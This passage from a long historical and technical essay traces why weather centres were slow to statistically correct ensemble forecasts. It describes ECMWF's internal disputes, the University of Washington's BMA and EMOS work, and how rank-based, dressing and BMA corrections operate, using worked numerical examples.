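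According to Persson, the rivalry predates ECMWF. In the late 1950s, a comparison led by Edward Lorenz found statistical and numerical forecasting roughly equal. Numerical forecasting then became the better method, and some modellers began to predict that nobody would need human forecasters within five or ten years. Persson first heard this prediction in 1966, and later found evidence that it had been a ploy to get funding from governments, which cared more about cheaper forecasts than better ones. Forecasters resented the prediction, and both sides used verification statistics to argue against each other. Few groups were therefore inclined to support statistical correction. Modellers saw it as a rival to their models, and some forecasters feared automatic systems that seemed to do an experienced forecaster's work.

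All of this comes from one participant, Persson. He worked at ECMWF from 1991 to 2001 and saw the ensemble's launch at first hand, but he wrote about it two decades later, as a campaigner for probabilities. Other participants give stronger support for his related claims about the status of the single forecast.

### An ensemble to rate the single forecast

According to Persson, probabilities were not a high priority when ECMWF launched its ensemble, which was mainly meant to tell forecasters how far they could trust the latest detailed single forecast. The American scientist Joe Tribbia, who helped build the system in 1991–92, likewise describes its aim as "the prediction of forecast reliability" in the recollections by Barkmeijer and colleagues. But Tim Palmer, who led the team, had wanted a fully probabilistic system since 1986. Some thought even predicting reliability was a distraction,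 including a manager from a meteorological institution, quoted by Persson, who wanted better forecasts rather than an index of how wrong they were.

An ensemble doesn't have to be calibrated to show when a single forecast is less trustworthy. Suppose the true standard deviation is 2 degrees on settled nights and 4 degrees on unsettled ones, but the ensemble gives 1 and 2 degrees. Its probabilities are far too confident, but it still correctly shows which nights are less certain. A forecaster who only wants to know whether to trust tonight's single forecast has little reason to notice the error.

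Persson also describes resistance to the ensemble mean, although it was more accurate than the single forecast in the medium range. The modellers saw it as another competitor. The ensemble's developers feared that forecasters who had the mean would lose interest in probabilities. Because about a dozen members are enough for a good mean, its success could also have weakened the case for larger ensembles and faster computers. In public, all of them argued that an average of many forecasts is not a physically possible state of the atmosphere. Persson considers this true but irrelevant if the aim is to minimise error.

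ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee did not officially recognize probabilities until 1995. Persson suspects it did so partly to justify enlarging the ensemble the following year. Before that, he says, only two sections of ECMWF had promoted probabilities, mainly in training courses. Robert Mureau, who worked on the ensemble until 1992, also remembers Persson and two colleagues pressing for such training from the beginning.

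The committee, and its chairman in particular, doubted that counting ensemble members gives a probability. They asked how anyone could know that the members were equally likely, and thought only MOS could supply probabilities. Their objection was largely right, though Persson presents it as an obstacle. The ensemble was underdispersed, so the fraction of members with rain was not a calibrated probability, but a correction learned from past forecasts could have made it one. The committee's doubts could have been an argument for making that correction, but they instead delayed the ensemble's probabilities, which ECMWF then issued mostly uncorrected.

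Some people still wanted a single answer from the ensemble. In December 2000 Udo Gärtner, who headed the German weather service and presided over ECMWF's Council, asked the centre to find out which of the 50 members was "the best".

### The dispute over freezing the model

The modellers had good reason to keep changing their models. Removing the cause of an error improves every variable that depends on it, including in places where nobody takes measurements. Palmer recalls that the probabilities from the Met Office's monthly ensemble in the 1980s were not very reliable, partly because the model had severe biases. An early version had such a strong westerly bias that it was useless for long-range forecasting. Palmer and his colleagues responded by adding a formula for mountain drag, which the model had lacked. A regression could have corrected the forecast temperature in London, but it would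 have left the model's winds unchanged.

A statistical correction can also go out of date when the model changes. Suppose a model's temperature forecasts are 2 degrees too cold on average and have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. Adding 2 degrees to each forecast reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error from 3.6 degrees to 3. The modellers then remove the bias and reduce the random errors to 2.8 degrees. If the old correction still adds 2 degrees, the typical error rises to 3.4, so people receive a worse forecast even though the model has improved.

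A better model can also make forecasts sharper. Eckel, Glahn and colleagues (2010), in *National Mesoscale Probabilistic Prediction*, cite evidence that improving the ensemble, especially its resolution, makes forecasts more skilful even after statistical correction. They argue that an ensemble with grid points 10 km or more apart could give reliable probabilities of thunderstorms, but a grid of 4 km or less would give sharper ones because it can simulate the storms directly. They also accept that producing long, consistent sets of past forecasts "may slow down model development".

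*Estimating and Validating Uncertainty*, a chapter of a 2006 National Academies report on American forecasting, gives two years as the typical training period for MOS. If models gain a day of forecast range per decade, a model that is two years out of date loses about five hours of range, whereas MOS gains about a day on Persson's estimate. Freezing the model would therefore have been worthwhile for forecasting the temperature at a weather station, but not for forecasting a storm over the open ocean, which MOS could do little to improve. Centres could have avoided this choice by running the old and new models side by side, but that would have required extra computing.

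Canada's weather service struggled to maintain its MOS forecasts even though people there generally valued statistical correction, as Wilson and Casati (2020) recall in *Statistical Postprocessing of Operational NWP Output*. The service introduced MOS forecasts of wind, temperature and the probability of rain in 1986. But the models soon began to change more often, and a second model doubled the work and data storage needed. When the developers ran the MOS wind equations on a new model without refitting them, the forecasts got worse. By 1989 the service had replaced all its MOS forecasts with perfect prog, which doesn't need an archive of the model's forecasts.

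The difficulty was real but solvable. In 1996, Canada's developers began work on a version of MOS that gradually blends in data from a new model, starting about a month after the model changes. It was in use for temperature by 2000. Canada's two statistical groups typically had only about three scientists each, so the solution did not require a large organization. Wilson and Casati blame budget cuts for some of the delay in the 1990s. There was also little pressure to act. The wind forecasts introduced in 1989 had been tuned to one version of the model and stayed in use through several later changes. Wilson and Casati think the quality of these forecasts must have fallen, but no forecaster complained.

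Many European services compromised by using a Kalman filter, which updates a correction as each new error comes in. In a simple version, the estimated bias moves a tenth of the way towards the latest error every day. After a model change like the one in the example, the unwanted 2-degree correction would shrink to about 0.2 degrees in 22 days. Modellers accepted the filter because they didn't have to freeze anything. But the Canadian developers found it hard to apply to categories such as rain or no rain, so it suited single temperature forecasts better than probabilities.

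### MOS was designed for single forecasts

Even a centre that welcomed MOS could not simply apply it to every member of an ensemble. Gneiting points out that if regression turns each member into a best single estimate, the corrected ensemble will be underdispersed.

Suppose a large ensemble is perfectly calibrated. Its mean varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and its members differ from the mean with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. The best regression on a single member multiplies that member's departure from the long-term average by

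$$\frac{4^2}{4^2+3^2} = 0.64$$

This makes sense for one forecast, because part of its departure is chance. But applying the same equation to all the members also multiplies the spread by 0.64, from 3 degrees to 1.9. Meanwhile the typical error of the ensemble mean rises from 3 degrees to 3.3, so the correction makes a calibrated ensemble overconfident.

The US weather service had a similar problem with an experimental version of MOS for ensembles, according to the National Academies. Its predictors included the long-term average, and at long range all the members moved towards that average. As a result, they agreed more closely when the forecast was least certain.

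The lack of a suitable method is a reasonable excuse for the first few years. Gneiting dates the pioneering work on calibrating ensembles to 1997 and 1998, and two of the leading methods appeared in 2005. The excuse is weaker after that, especially for ECMWF, whose own researchers had successfully tested one of those methods by 2008.

### Did anyone want probabilities?

Bob Glahn, who helped develop MOS in the United States, thinks probability forecasts spread slowly there partly because the public has not demanded them. Forecasters who are confident in their usual service, he argues, see little reason to produce something nobody has requested. He says some meteorologists also doubt that the public understands probabilities. Glahn disagrees, and thinks people who misread a 30% chance of rain may be unsure what event the forecast refers to, rather than confused about the probability.

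The American experience supports Persson. The public in the United States had received rain probabilities since 1965, while he says European meteorologists still regarded such forecasts as difficult. He doubts that Americans are cleverer than Europeans and thinks they have had more practice. He remembers that the keenest supporter of probabilities at ECMWF in 1992 was the chef in the staff restaurant. The chef drove to work every day and listened to a local radio station's probabilities of slippery roads, and over the years he had learned what they meant.

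But familiarity with rain probabilities did not create a demand for other kinds. The US service dropped most of its MOS probabilities for visibility and cloud height because its own forecasters rarely used them. An experienced Dutch forecaster told Mureau after an ECMWF training course that he no longer dared to make a forecast, then went home and made single-valued forecasts as before. His daily routine required him to fill in tables with numbers, and he felt it was his duty to decide for the user.

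Mureau concludes that people do not want probability forecasts, although they should want them, but his own examples are less discouraging. The Dutch railways, for example, asked for a warning whenever the chance of heavy snow exceeded 10%. They accepted the resulting false alarms because running fewer trains for a day was better than leaving passengers stranded.

Doubts about whether the public would understand probabilities can explain why a centre might not publish them, but not why it would publish uncorrected ones, since a calibrated 30% is no harder to understand than an overconfident 10%. Weak demand matters more, because a centre has less incentive to improve its probabilities if users don't check them.

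Some forecasters preferred poorly calibrated probabilities. In the early 1980s, Canadian developers compared two statistical methods for forecasting rainfall amounts. Regression gave more reliable probabilities, while the alternative gave high and low probabilities more often. The service chose the alternative, although it scored slightly worse at most ranges. Wilson and Casati explain that its exaggerated probabilities of heavy rain gave forecasters a "heads up". The service later rejected MOS for some medium-range forecasts. The MOS forecasts moved towards the average as skill declined, which might have improved their scores, but the service considered them too cautious to be useful as alerts.

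Glahn also mentions the amount of data, estimating that a temperature's probability distribution takes about ten times as many numbers as a single forecast. This was a serious burden when the service sent its forecasts by teletypewriter. But the amount of data is a poor reason not to correct an ensemble, which already has dozens of values for each temperature. If the errors are roughly normal, a corrected forecast needs only a mean and a standard deviation.

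His last reason, training, is more convincing. Glahn found that new meteorologists usually had at most one course in statistics. The US government did not require even that, and let applicants choose about three courses from 11 subjects that included statistics. The World Meteorological Organization's 2001 training guidelines did not mention statistics. When the American Meteorological Society revised its advice to universities in 2010, Glahn had to lobby to get the words "probability" and "statistics" included.

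Poor training could explain why many forecasters distrusted probabilities or failed to see that ensemble probabilities were overconfident. It cannot fully explain the delay, because the US service developed MOS with a workforce from the same universities. A few specialists were enough to build a correction, as in Canada, but they also needed a manager willing to use it. Glahn gives much of the credit for the national MOS rain forecasts of 1972 to Harlan Saylor, a senior manager who recognized that statistics had a place beside numerical prediction.

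### American criticism from 2006 to 2010

The National Research Council wrote *Completing the Forecast* (2006) after the US weather service asked for advice on uncertainty. The report concluded that the early successes of numerical prediction had strengthened the habit of issuing forecasts without stating their uncertainty, and that some people saw stating it as a weakness. It found that the service did little to correct its ensembles statistically and did not correct the short-range ensemble at all. The service's MOS probabilities still came from single forecasts.

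The committee recognized that money and staff were limited and that scientists in the service had already made similar recommendations internally. But it found that one small part of the service, the Space Environment Center, did much better. The centre, which forecasts solar and magnetic storms, published probabilities and error bars with records of how its forecasts had performed. It had far fewer products to manage, but the committee thought its success in working with users had more to do with culture than with resources. The centre had joined the weather service only in January 2005, after developing close ties with researchers and users elsewhere.

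One of the committee's nine main recommendations was that a senior leader should act as a "champion" for uncertainty. Saylor had filled a similar role for MOS. Douglas Hilderbrand (2011) of the weather service accepted that the report had identified a major gap in the service's forecasts.

In *The Challenge of Mesoscale Probabilistic Weather Prediction and Communication*, presented to a national workshop in September 2009, the meteorologist Cliff Mass was harsher, saying that the United States had lost its lead in detailed probability forecasts. The weather service's short-range ensemble had grid points 32 km or more apart and no statistical correction, and its mean was less accurate than the service's single global forecast. He called the technology for getting probabilities from MOS "relatively stagnant", while Canada was already using the newer Bayesian model averaging. He blamed a lack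 of resources and coordination, a gap between researchers and operational staff, and "not-invented-here attitudes". Mass was not a neutral judge of those attitudes, because he worked at the University of Washington, which ran its own regional ensemble. He rated the weather service's global ensembles more highly.

Eckel and colleagues, including Mass, Glahn and other scientists from inside the weather service, wrote the white paper that followed the workshop. Its tone is more conciliatory. They also point out that researchers had published many correction methods but rarely compared them on the same ensemble. Glahn makes the same complaint. A centre that wanted to correct its forecasts therefore could not easily tell which method to adopt. Eckel and colleagues proposed that an independent body test the methods on common data and recommend one or a few for operational use.

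These critics saw statistical correction as only part of the answer, and not the most urgent part. The National Research Council and the white paper both called for a finer grid too. Mass was still campaigning for one in 2017. He called the lack of computing power an excuse, because the weather service's new computers were only half used.

### Why ECMWF corrected its seasonal forecasts

By 2014 ECMWF relied heavily on statistical correction for its forecasts of the coming months. Gneiting reports that its seasonal system used forecasts for past dates to correct the bias and variance. In the medium range, ECMWF used statistical correction operationally only for an index of extreme weather and some flood-warning products. Since the same centre ran both systems, a general hostility to statistics can't fully explain why it left most of its medium-range forecasts uncorrected.

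Errors are much harder to ignore in a seasonal forecast than in a medium-range one. Suppose a seasonal model becomes 2 degrees too cold by its third month, while the year-to-year differences in winter temperature it is used to predict are about half a degree. Without a correction, it would forecast an unusually cold winter every year. A medium-range forecast with a smaller bias is still useful, so a centre can issue it uncorrected and promise to improve the next version.

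Nobody could seriously offer a single detailed forecast for a day three months ahead, so corrected seasonal ensembles did not have to compete with one. Long-range forecasters, such as those at the Met Office in the 1980s, were also used to probabilities, whereas Palmer notes that ensembles did not fit the established way of making medium-range forecasts.

The two medium-range exceptions follow the same pattern. The index of extreme weather uses forecasts for past dates to allow for differences between the model's climate and the real one. Without this, a model that regularly forecast too much wind would keep triggering warnings of exceptional gales. Flood forecasts are also sensitive to bias, because a river model adds up rain over a whole basin and can turn a small, persistent error into a false flood warning.

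ECMWF's role as a supplier to national weather services may have contributed to the delay. The national services had the local observations and used statistics every day, but they typically corrected only the detailed single forecast. Gneiting lists what 20 of them did with ECMWF's forecasts, according to their reports from 2009 to 2012. Eighteen corrected for bias, 12 of them with a Kalman filter, but only three (Austria, France and Hungary) reported calibrating the ensemble. ECMWF's own research had shown how much calibration could improve the ensemble, but ECMWF had not made it part of its daily medium-range forecasts.

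## How did statisticians come to work on ensembles, and how much of the change was theirs?

Adrian Raftery and Tilmann Gneiting developed two of the leading methods for correcting an ensemble in the statistics department at the University of Washington. Their project was funded by the Navy and also included meteorologists and psychologists. The statisticians deserve much of the credit for correcting whole ensembles and for the theory of how to judge the results. But Raftery's account of the history leaves out meteorologists who had used statistics effectively since the 1960s.

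### From whales to weather

Raftery had met a similar problem in work on whaling quotas. The International Whaling Commission needed to know how many bowhead whales Inuit hunters could take without shrinking the population. Its scientists ran a population model several times, with high, central and low values for birth and death rates, and treated the range of results as a rough prediction interval. Raftery (2014), in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, recalls that the commission's scientific committee rejected this practice in 1991 because the range had no probabilistic meaning. He and his colleagues then gave the uncertain inputs probability distributions and calculated the distribution of the model's output, a method they called Bayesian melding. The committee took the 5th percentile of that distribution as the upper limit for the catch.

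A weather ensemble poses much the same problem, since it too is a handful of runs of a deterministic model, and the range of those runs has no guaranteed probability of containing the outcome. Raftery had also worked on Bayesian model averaging, which combines competing models and weights each by its estimated probability. In *Interview with Adrian Raftery* (Alkema, Murphy and Raftery 2023), he says that he and David Madigan coined the term "model averaging" in a 1994 paper.

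The Office of Naval Research gave $5,156,827 to the weather project, which Raftery led. The summary in the University of Washington's *Integration & visualization of multi-source information for mesoscale meteorology* says that forecasts had unknown levels of uncertainty, particularly in regions with few observations. It proposes to extend melding and model averaging to regional weather models, and to find good ways of displaying the results. In March 2005, Tewson's *A Real-Time Forecast Uncertainty and Verification System for the UW Mesoscale Ensemble* described the project as more than four years old, which puts its start around the beginning of 2001.

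### What each group brought

The meteorologist Cliff Mass brought an ensemble that he and his colleagues had started in January 2000 with five members. Each member ran the same regional model from a different estimate of the atmosphere made by a weather centre. Using the centres' existing estimates gave the group varied starting states with little extra work. By 2009 the group was running two ensembles, one of 15 members and one of 80. *Mesoscale Probabilistic Prediction over the Northwest*, by Mass, Raftery and colleagues, reports that inexpensive clusters of ordinary computers were enough to run them.

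The five-member ensemble had the usual fault of too narrow a range, in a severe form. A calibrated ensemble of that size would have contained the observed temperature within its range in about 67% of cases, but *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* (Raftery, 2005) reports only 29% for temperature near the ground. Yet the correlation between the spread and the size of the error reached 0.64 in some cases, not far below the theoretical ceiling of about 0.80. The spread was therefore worth correcting rather than discarding, because it was a good guide to which forecasts were less certain.

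The statisticians supplied the correction. They submitted a paper on Bayesian model averaging (BMA) in December 2003 and one on ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) in May 2004, and both appeared in 2005. BMA builds a weighted mixture of distributions, one around each bias-corrected member, whereas EMOS fits a single distribution by regression on the ensemble. The university's Applied Physics Laboratory turned BMA into a website that calculated new weights every day from recent forecasts and observations. Tewson says in *Communicating probability with real-time calibrated forecasts* that drawing one map could take almost 100,000 probability calculations, which the computer finished in a second or two.

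The psychologists, led by Buz Hunt and Susan Joslyn, studied the people who would use the forecasts. Jones and Joslyn, in *The MURI Uncertainty Monitor (MUM)*, describe watching four Navy forecasters on Whidbey Island, Washington, who talked through their reasoning as they wrote airfield forecasts. All four tried to judge how far to trust the numerical models, but they worked under time pressure, with frequent interruptions, and most relied on rules of thumb. The researchers saw none of them use an ensemble or a probability product. Four people are a very small sample, although a follow-up questionnaire gave similar results. Better calibration alone would probably have changed little in that office, because the forecasters were unsure how and when to use an ensemble.

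### How people read a chance of rain

The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) describes three experiments, funded by the National Science Foundation, in which Joslyn's group tested how more than 450 students understood the chance of rain. In the first, each student saw a forecast with a low or high chance of rain and an icon illustrating it, then was asked how much of the time it would rain and over how much of the region. The right answer to both questions was "can't tell from this forecast", and only 43% gave it both times. Those who got it wrong were more likely to say they would carry an umbrella or wear a hooded jacket, as if rain were certain somewhere in the region or for part of the day.

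In the third experiment, 52% answered correctly. Errors were significantly less likely when the forecast also stated the chance of no rain. The results fit Glahn's suggestion that people who misread a 30% chance of rain are unsure what event the percentage refers to, though the students tested were hardly typical of the public.

In another experiment, people decided whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots. They made few errors when given the probability that the wind would exceed that speed, and far more when given the probability that it would stay below it. Both probabilities give the same information, so the wording has to match the decision.

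### Do probabilities improve decisions?

LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014) tested decisions more directly, with an experiment on road salting. LeClerc, a doctoral student of Joslyn's, had 304 participants manage a town's roads for 120 simulated winter days. Each day they could pay $1,000 for salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was cheaper on average when the chance of freezing exceeded 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. Participants could win a little real money by managing their budgets well.

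All four groups saw a forecast low temperature. One group saw nothing else, and a second also got advice on whether to salt. The other two got the chance of frost, either as a percentage or as a number of days in 100. The forecasts had typical errors for half of the days and errors twice as large for the other half, and LeClerc varied which half came first. He compared the expected cost of each decision with that of the best one, so that luck would not affect the results. The table gives the average excess cost per day for participants who had the smaller errors first.

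| Information added to the temperature | Smaller errors | Doubled errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | $140 | $521 |
| Advice to salt or not | $127 | $459 |
| Chance of frost as a percentage | $91 | $355 |
| Chance of frost as days in 100 | $89 | $320 |

The probabilities helped, and people who had them also trusted the forecasts more, rating them 2.6 to 2.8 out of 5, compared with 2.1 for the temperature alone. The poor result for advice is surprising, because the advice followed the 17% rule exactly and anyone who always obeyed it would have had no excess cost. Participants evidently did not, and they rated forecasts with advice hardly more trustworthy than the temperature alone.

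However, the benefit disappeared among participants who had the doubled errors first. In that half of the experiment, the excess cost was $452 with a percentage and $453 without one, and the difference remained insignificant when the forecasts improved. The early errors seem to have put people off the forecasts, with or without a percentage. This weakens Raftery's conclusion from the group's experiments that calibrated probabilities improve decisions and increase trust. LeClerc's test also provides little evidence about calibration, because it compared reliable frost probabilities with none, rather than with the overconfident ones that an uncorrected ensemble would give.

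### Probcast

The project's public website, Probcast, opened in 2005 and covered the Pacific Northwest. For temperature it gave the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, so the observed value should fall between the outer two 80% of the time. For rain and snow it gave the 90th percentile, which the actual amount should exceed only one time in ten. It also gave the chance of freezing temperatures and of precipitation above 0.01, 0.25 and 1 inch, and left the space blank when the chance was below 5%. The designers chose a pie-shaped icon for the chance of rain because it had caused the fewest misunderstandings in the experiments.

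Raftery reports about two million visits to the site, or roughly 900 a day if they cover the six years to 2011. That is respectable for a regional site without a large institution behind it. Almost nobody asked for intervals wider than 80%. The National Research Council's 2006 report cited the site as a possible model for communicating uncertainty.

In May 2009 Raftery presented the work to visitors from the US weather service and offered to help extend it to the whole country. In his slides, *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting via Bayesian Model Averaging* (Raftery 2009), he called Probcast the first operational website with calibrated forecasts based on full probability distributions. The claim depends on the phrase "full probability distributions", because the weather service had been publishing reliable probabilities of rain since the 1960s.

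### Checking Raftery's dates

In 2023, Raftery told Alkema and colleagues that numerical weather prediction was about 120 years old and had not used statistics effectively until recently. He said ensemble forecasting "hadn't yielded well-calibrated results despite 40 years of effort" when his group began working on it. The dates of the main events provide a check on both figures.

| Event | Year | Years before the project (2001) | Years before the interview (2023) |
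|---|---|---|---|
| Bjerknes proposes numerical prediction | 1904 | 97 | 119 |
| First computer forecast | 1950 | 51 | 73 |
| First routine computer forecasts | 1954 | 47 | 69 |
| Epstein's theory of forecasting uncertainty | 1969 | 32 | 54 |
| Leith proposes a random sample of forecasts | 1974 | 27 | 49 |
| Met Office's monthly lagged ensemble | 1985 | 16 | 38 |
| First routine medium-range ensembles | 1992 | 9 | 31 |

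The idea of numerical prediction is 120 years old, but the working practice is much younger, because forecasters had no routine computer forecasts to correct until the mid-1950s.

The figure of 40 years is harder to defend. Forty years before the project began was 1961, eight years before Epstein's theory. Forty years before the interview was 1983, close to the first lagged ensembles, but almost half of that period came after the Washington group had published its own methods. The best match is Lorenz's 1963 work on predictability, 38 years before the project, but that work did not attempt to build an ensemble. Raftery gave a better date in 2014, when he wrote that major agencies had produced ensembles since 1992 and that these were typically poorly calibrated.

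A remark in an interview can't be expected to give exact dates, but the difference affects the argument. Forty years of failed effort would suggest that meteorologists could not solve the problem without outside help. But they had run ensembles routinely for only nine years, after a long period in which few people worked on them, which suggests that they had only recently begun.

Raftery's claim about poor calibration is well supported. Mass's ensemble was badly overconfident, and so were the larger ones researchers examined around 2000, especially near the ground.

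### Meteorologists who already used statistics

Forecasters used statistics effectively to correct single forecasts, as the history of MOS shows, so the claim that numerical prediction made little effective use of statistics is wrong if it covers those corrections. The claim is also doubtful for the models themselves. Mass later started his ensemble from eight estimates of the atmosphere, three of which came from a method called optimal interpolation and the rest from related methods. All these methods use statistics to weigh observations against a short forecast according to the estimated errors of each.

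Even the Bayesian approach was not new to meteorology. Edward Epstein published *A Bayesian Approach to Decision Making in Applied Meteorology* in 1962, and Wilks notes that much of it concerns how to calibrate forecasts from a limited record. In 1966 Epstein applied the idea to probabilities of rain. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability $\rho$, and a user gives it as much weight as L past cases. If the forecaster has used that probability n times and rain followed r times, the corrected probability is

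$$\frac{L\rho + r}{L + n}$$

Suppose rain followed 14 of 40 forecasts of 50%. With L = 10, the value Epstein chose, the corrected probability is (5 + 14)/(10 + 40), or 38%. With more cases, it moves closer to the observed frequency. Epstein was therefore using Bayesian statistics to correct weather probabilities some forty years before BMA, although he was correcting a forecaster's judgment rather than an ensemble.

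Epstein's doctoral student Allan Murphy became the leading specialist in evaluating forecasts, and Murphy taught Daniel Wilks, who wrote a standard textbook on statistics for atmospheric scientists. So the field had its own statistical tradition well before the Washington project. Raftery describes something closer to the separation he had seen among the whale scientists, where people who built deterministic models and people who used statistics had little to do with each other. Persson's memories of ECMWF suggest that weather forecasting had a similar division, but with meteorologists on both sides.

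### Three contributions, with different owners

Meteorologists worked out how to correct a single forecast statistically. Klein, Glahn and Lowry had both perfect prog and MOS working by the end of the 1960s, before Raftery began his career. Gneiting acknowledges this in his 2014 review, where he cites both Glahn and Lowry's 1972 paper on MOS and his own 2005 article with Raftery for the principle that statistics can improve numerical forecasts.

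Credit for correcting ensembles is more evenly divided. Leith had applied a regression to an ensemble's output in 1974. Hamill and Colucci used past rank histograms to adjust an ensemble's probabilities in 1997 and 1998, and Anthony Eckel, who later worked with Mass, helped do something similar for rain in 1998. These adjustments were useful, but they were built around counts of where observations had fallen. BMA and EMOS gave a full distribution from a few fitted quantities, and other researchers could adapt them to different kinds of weather. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005) present BMA as a standard statistical method put to a new use, which is a fair description. EMOS takes its name from MOS, which it builds on.

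The Washington group's most original contribution may be the general theory of how to evaluate probabilistic forecasts, though here too it had predecessors. For yes-or-no events, Murphy and Winkler had shown in 1987 how to split the joint distribution of forecasts f and outcomes x into two parts:

$$p(f, x) = p(x \mid f)\,p(f)$$

The term $p(x \mid f)$ describes calibration, because it gives how often the event occurs after each forecast. The term $p(f)$ describes how often the forecaster uses each probability, and therefore how sharp the forecasts are. In 2007 Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery applied the same two properties to whole distributions and made it the explicit goal to maximize sharpness subject to calibration. They also distinguished several kinds of calibration, and a flat histogram tests only one of them.

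Gneiting and Raftery's other paper of that year was about which scores reward honesty. For a yes-or-no event, any arch-shaped curve above the interval from 0 to 1 defines such a score, with lower scores being better. When the forecaster announces a probability p, the score depends on the straight line that touches the curve at p. It is the line's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it doesn't.

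The arch for the Brier score is $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.3$ its height is 0.21 and its slope is 0.4, so the tangent line there has height 0.49 at $p = 1$ and 0.09 at $p = 0$. These are the Brier scores of a 30% forecast on a wet day and a dry day. If the forecaster believes the probability is $q$, the expected score is the height of the line at $q$. An arch never rises above its tangent lines, so the expected score is at least $q(1-q)$, and the forecaster gets that minimum by announcing $q$.

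The statistician Leonard Savage had published this result in 1971 for events with a fixed list of outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery extended it to forecasts of almost any kind, including the distributions that BMA and EMOS produce. Meteorologists already had good scores, such as Brier's, but with the theory they could tell which others were safe to use for comparing forecasts or fitting a correction.

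Raftery also told Alkema and colleagues that the project had a significant impact worldwide and led various agencies to adopt probabilistic methods. He had been more cautious in 2014, when he wrote that several agencies were considering and evaluating public probability forecasts beyond the chance of rain. Canada's use of BMA is one example of the project's influence. In the United States, people from the two traditions were working together by 2010, when Hamill and Joslyn both helped write the white paper by Eckel and colleagues.

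## How do the methods that correct an ensemble work?

Like MOS, the methods that correct an ensemble are fitted to past forecasts and observations. The earliest changed only the probabilities assigned to the ranges between and beyond the members. Later methods replace the members with a smooth distribution whose centre and width depend on the ensemble.

### Reassigning probability by rank

In 1997 Hamill and Colucci used the rank histogram, previously a test of ensembles, to correct them. If past observations fell in some bins more often than they should have, the forecaster gives those bins more probability in today's forecast.

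The correction can be large. The range of the University of Washington's five-member ensemble contained the observed temperature only 29% of the time. If the misses were equally common on both sides and the hits were spread evenly over the four inner bins, each end bin would get a probability of 35.5% and each inner bin about 7%, instead of 16.7% for all six. If today's members forecast 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 degrees, the chance of a temperature below 8 degrees would then rise from 16.7% to 35.5%.

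The method corrects bias and needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution inside the ensemble. But in this example 71% of the probability lies outside the ensemble's range, and the histogram doesn't show how far outside. The chance of frost could be anything from 0% to 35.5%, so the forecaster has to assume a shape for the tails. A large ensemble also has many bins to estimate, such as 51 for 50 members.

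In 1998 Hamill and Colucci applied the correction to rainfall forecasts from the prototype American short-range ensemble and compared the results with MOS on 13 days between September 1995 and January 1996. The corrected ensemble was more skilful than MOS in every rainfall category except the simplest, which was whether any measurable rain would fall. The test was short, but the result was good for an experimental system.

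They also found that rainfall distributions that depended only on the ensemble mean were as skilful as distributions whose width also varied with the ensemble spread. The ensemble's main advantage over a single run was supposed to be that it showed which days were more uncertain, but this ensemble could not do that for rain.

### Dressing the members with past errors

Roulston and Smith proposed a different approach, called dressing, in 2003. For each past forecast, they identified the best member and recorded its error. They then added each of these errors to every member of a new forecast, which produced a set of values around each one.

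Suppose the members forecast 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and the best members' past errors were −1, 0 and +1 degrees, equally often. Dressing adds each error to each member, giving nine equally likely values from 17 to 23 degrees. Their variance (3.33) is the members' variance (2.67) plus the errors' variance (0.67). Roulston and Smith used the best member's errors because an ordinary member's error already includes the differences between members, so adding it to each member would count the spread twice.

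It is hard to know which ensemble member was best. The member closest to the observed temperature may have been close by luck, so Roulston and Smith judged the members on many variables at once. Raftery and his co-authors object that this assumes a single member was best for all the variables. Their own method leaves the identity of the best member uncertain.

### Bayesian model averaging

BMA also puts a distribution around each member, but the members can have different weights. If $f_k$ is the forecast of member k, the probability density of the temperature y is

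$$p(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, g_k(y \mid f_k)$$

Here $g_k$ is a normal distribution with mean $a_k + b_k f_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The weight $w_k$ is the estimated probability that member $k$ is the best, so the weights add up to 1.

Raftery and his co-authors first use ordinary regression of past observations on each member's forecasts to find $a_k$ and $b_k$, which correct the member's bias. They then choose the weights and $\sigma$ by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the past observations most probable. As in logistic regression, the computer has to start from a guess and improve it, here by repeating two steps.

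The first step divides the credit for each past observation among the members. Suppose two members have equal weights, their corrected forecasts were 10 and 14 degrees, $\sigma$ is 2 degrees and the observation was 11. The observation is 2.7 times as probable under the first member's distribution as under the second's, so the first gets 73% of the credit and the second 27%. In the second step, each member's new weight is its average credit over the past cases, and the new $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error, weighted by credit. The computer repeats both steps until the values almost stop changing. Finally, the developers adjust $\sigma$ to get the lowest CRPS on the past data.

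In a forecast for Packwood, Washington, on June 14, 2000, two of the five ensemble members predicted about 11 degrees Celsius and the other three predicted 17 to 19 degrees. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) produced a distribution with two peaks, giving 46% of the weight to the cooler pair and 54% to the warmer three. The observed temperature was 19.5 degrees, higher than any member predicted but within BMA's 90% interval.

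A member's weight depends on what its forecasts add to the others' as well as on its accuracy. One of the three warmer members had the third-smallest errors of the five over the previous weeks, but its weight was only 3% because its forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with another member's and added almost nothing. Leaving it out hardly changed the scores, and the university dropped it from the ensemble that August.

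The variance of a BMA forecast has two parts. If $\tilde{f}_k = a_k + b_k f_k$ is a corrected member and $\bar{f}$ is the weighted average of the corrected members, the variance is

$$\sum_{k} w_k (\tilde{f}_k - \bar{f})^2 + \sigma^2$$

The first part is the disagreement between members, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew which member was best. At Packwood the first part was about 8.5. If $\sigma$ were 2.5 degrees, the total variance would be 14.8, a standard deviation of 3.8 degrees. On a day when all the members agreed, the standard deviation would still be 2.5 degrees. Counting members leaves out $\sigma^2$, which is why an ensemble can be overconfident even though its spread is larger on the days when its errors are larger.

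The original test used 48-hour forecasts for the Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000. For each day, the group fitted the method to the previous 25 days. BMA's 66.7% intervals contained the observed temperature 66.9% of the time, and its 90% intervals did so 90.0% of the time. The 90% intervals averaged 9.6 degrees wide, about a third of the width of intervals based on climate alone. The test covered only one spring, but *Calibrated surface temperature forecasts from the Canadian ensemble prediction system* describes later experiments covering a full year with a 16-member ensemble.

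### Did BMA have too few adjustable parts?

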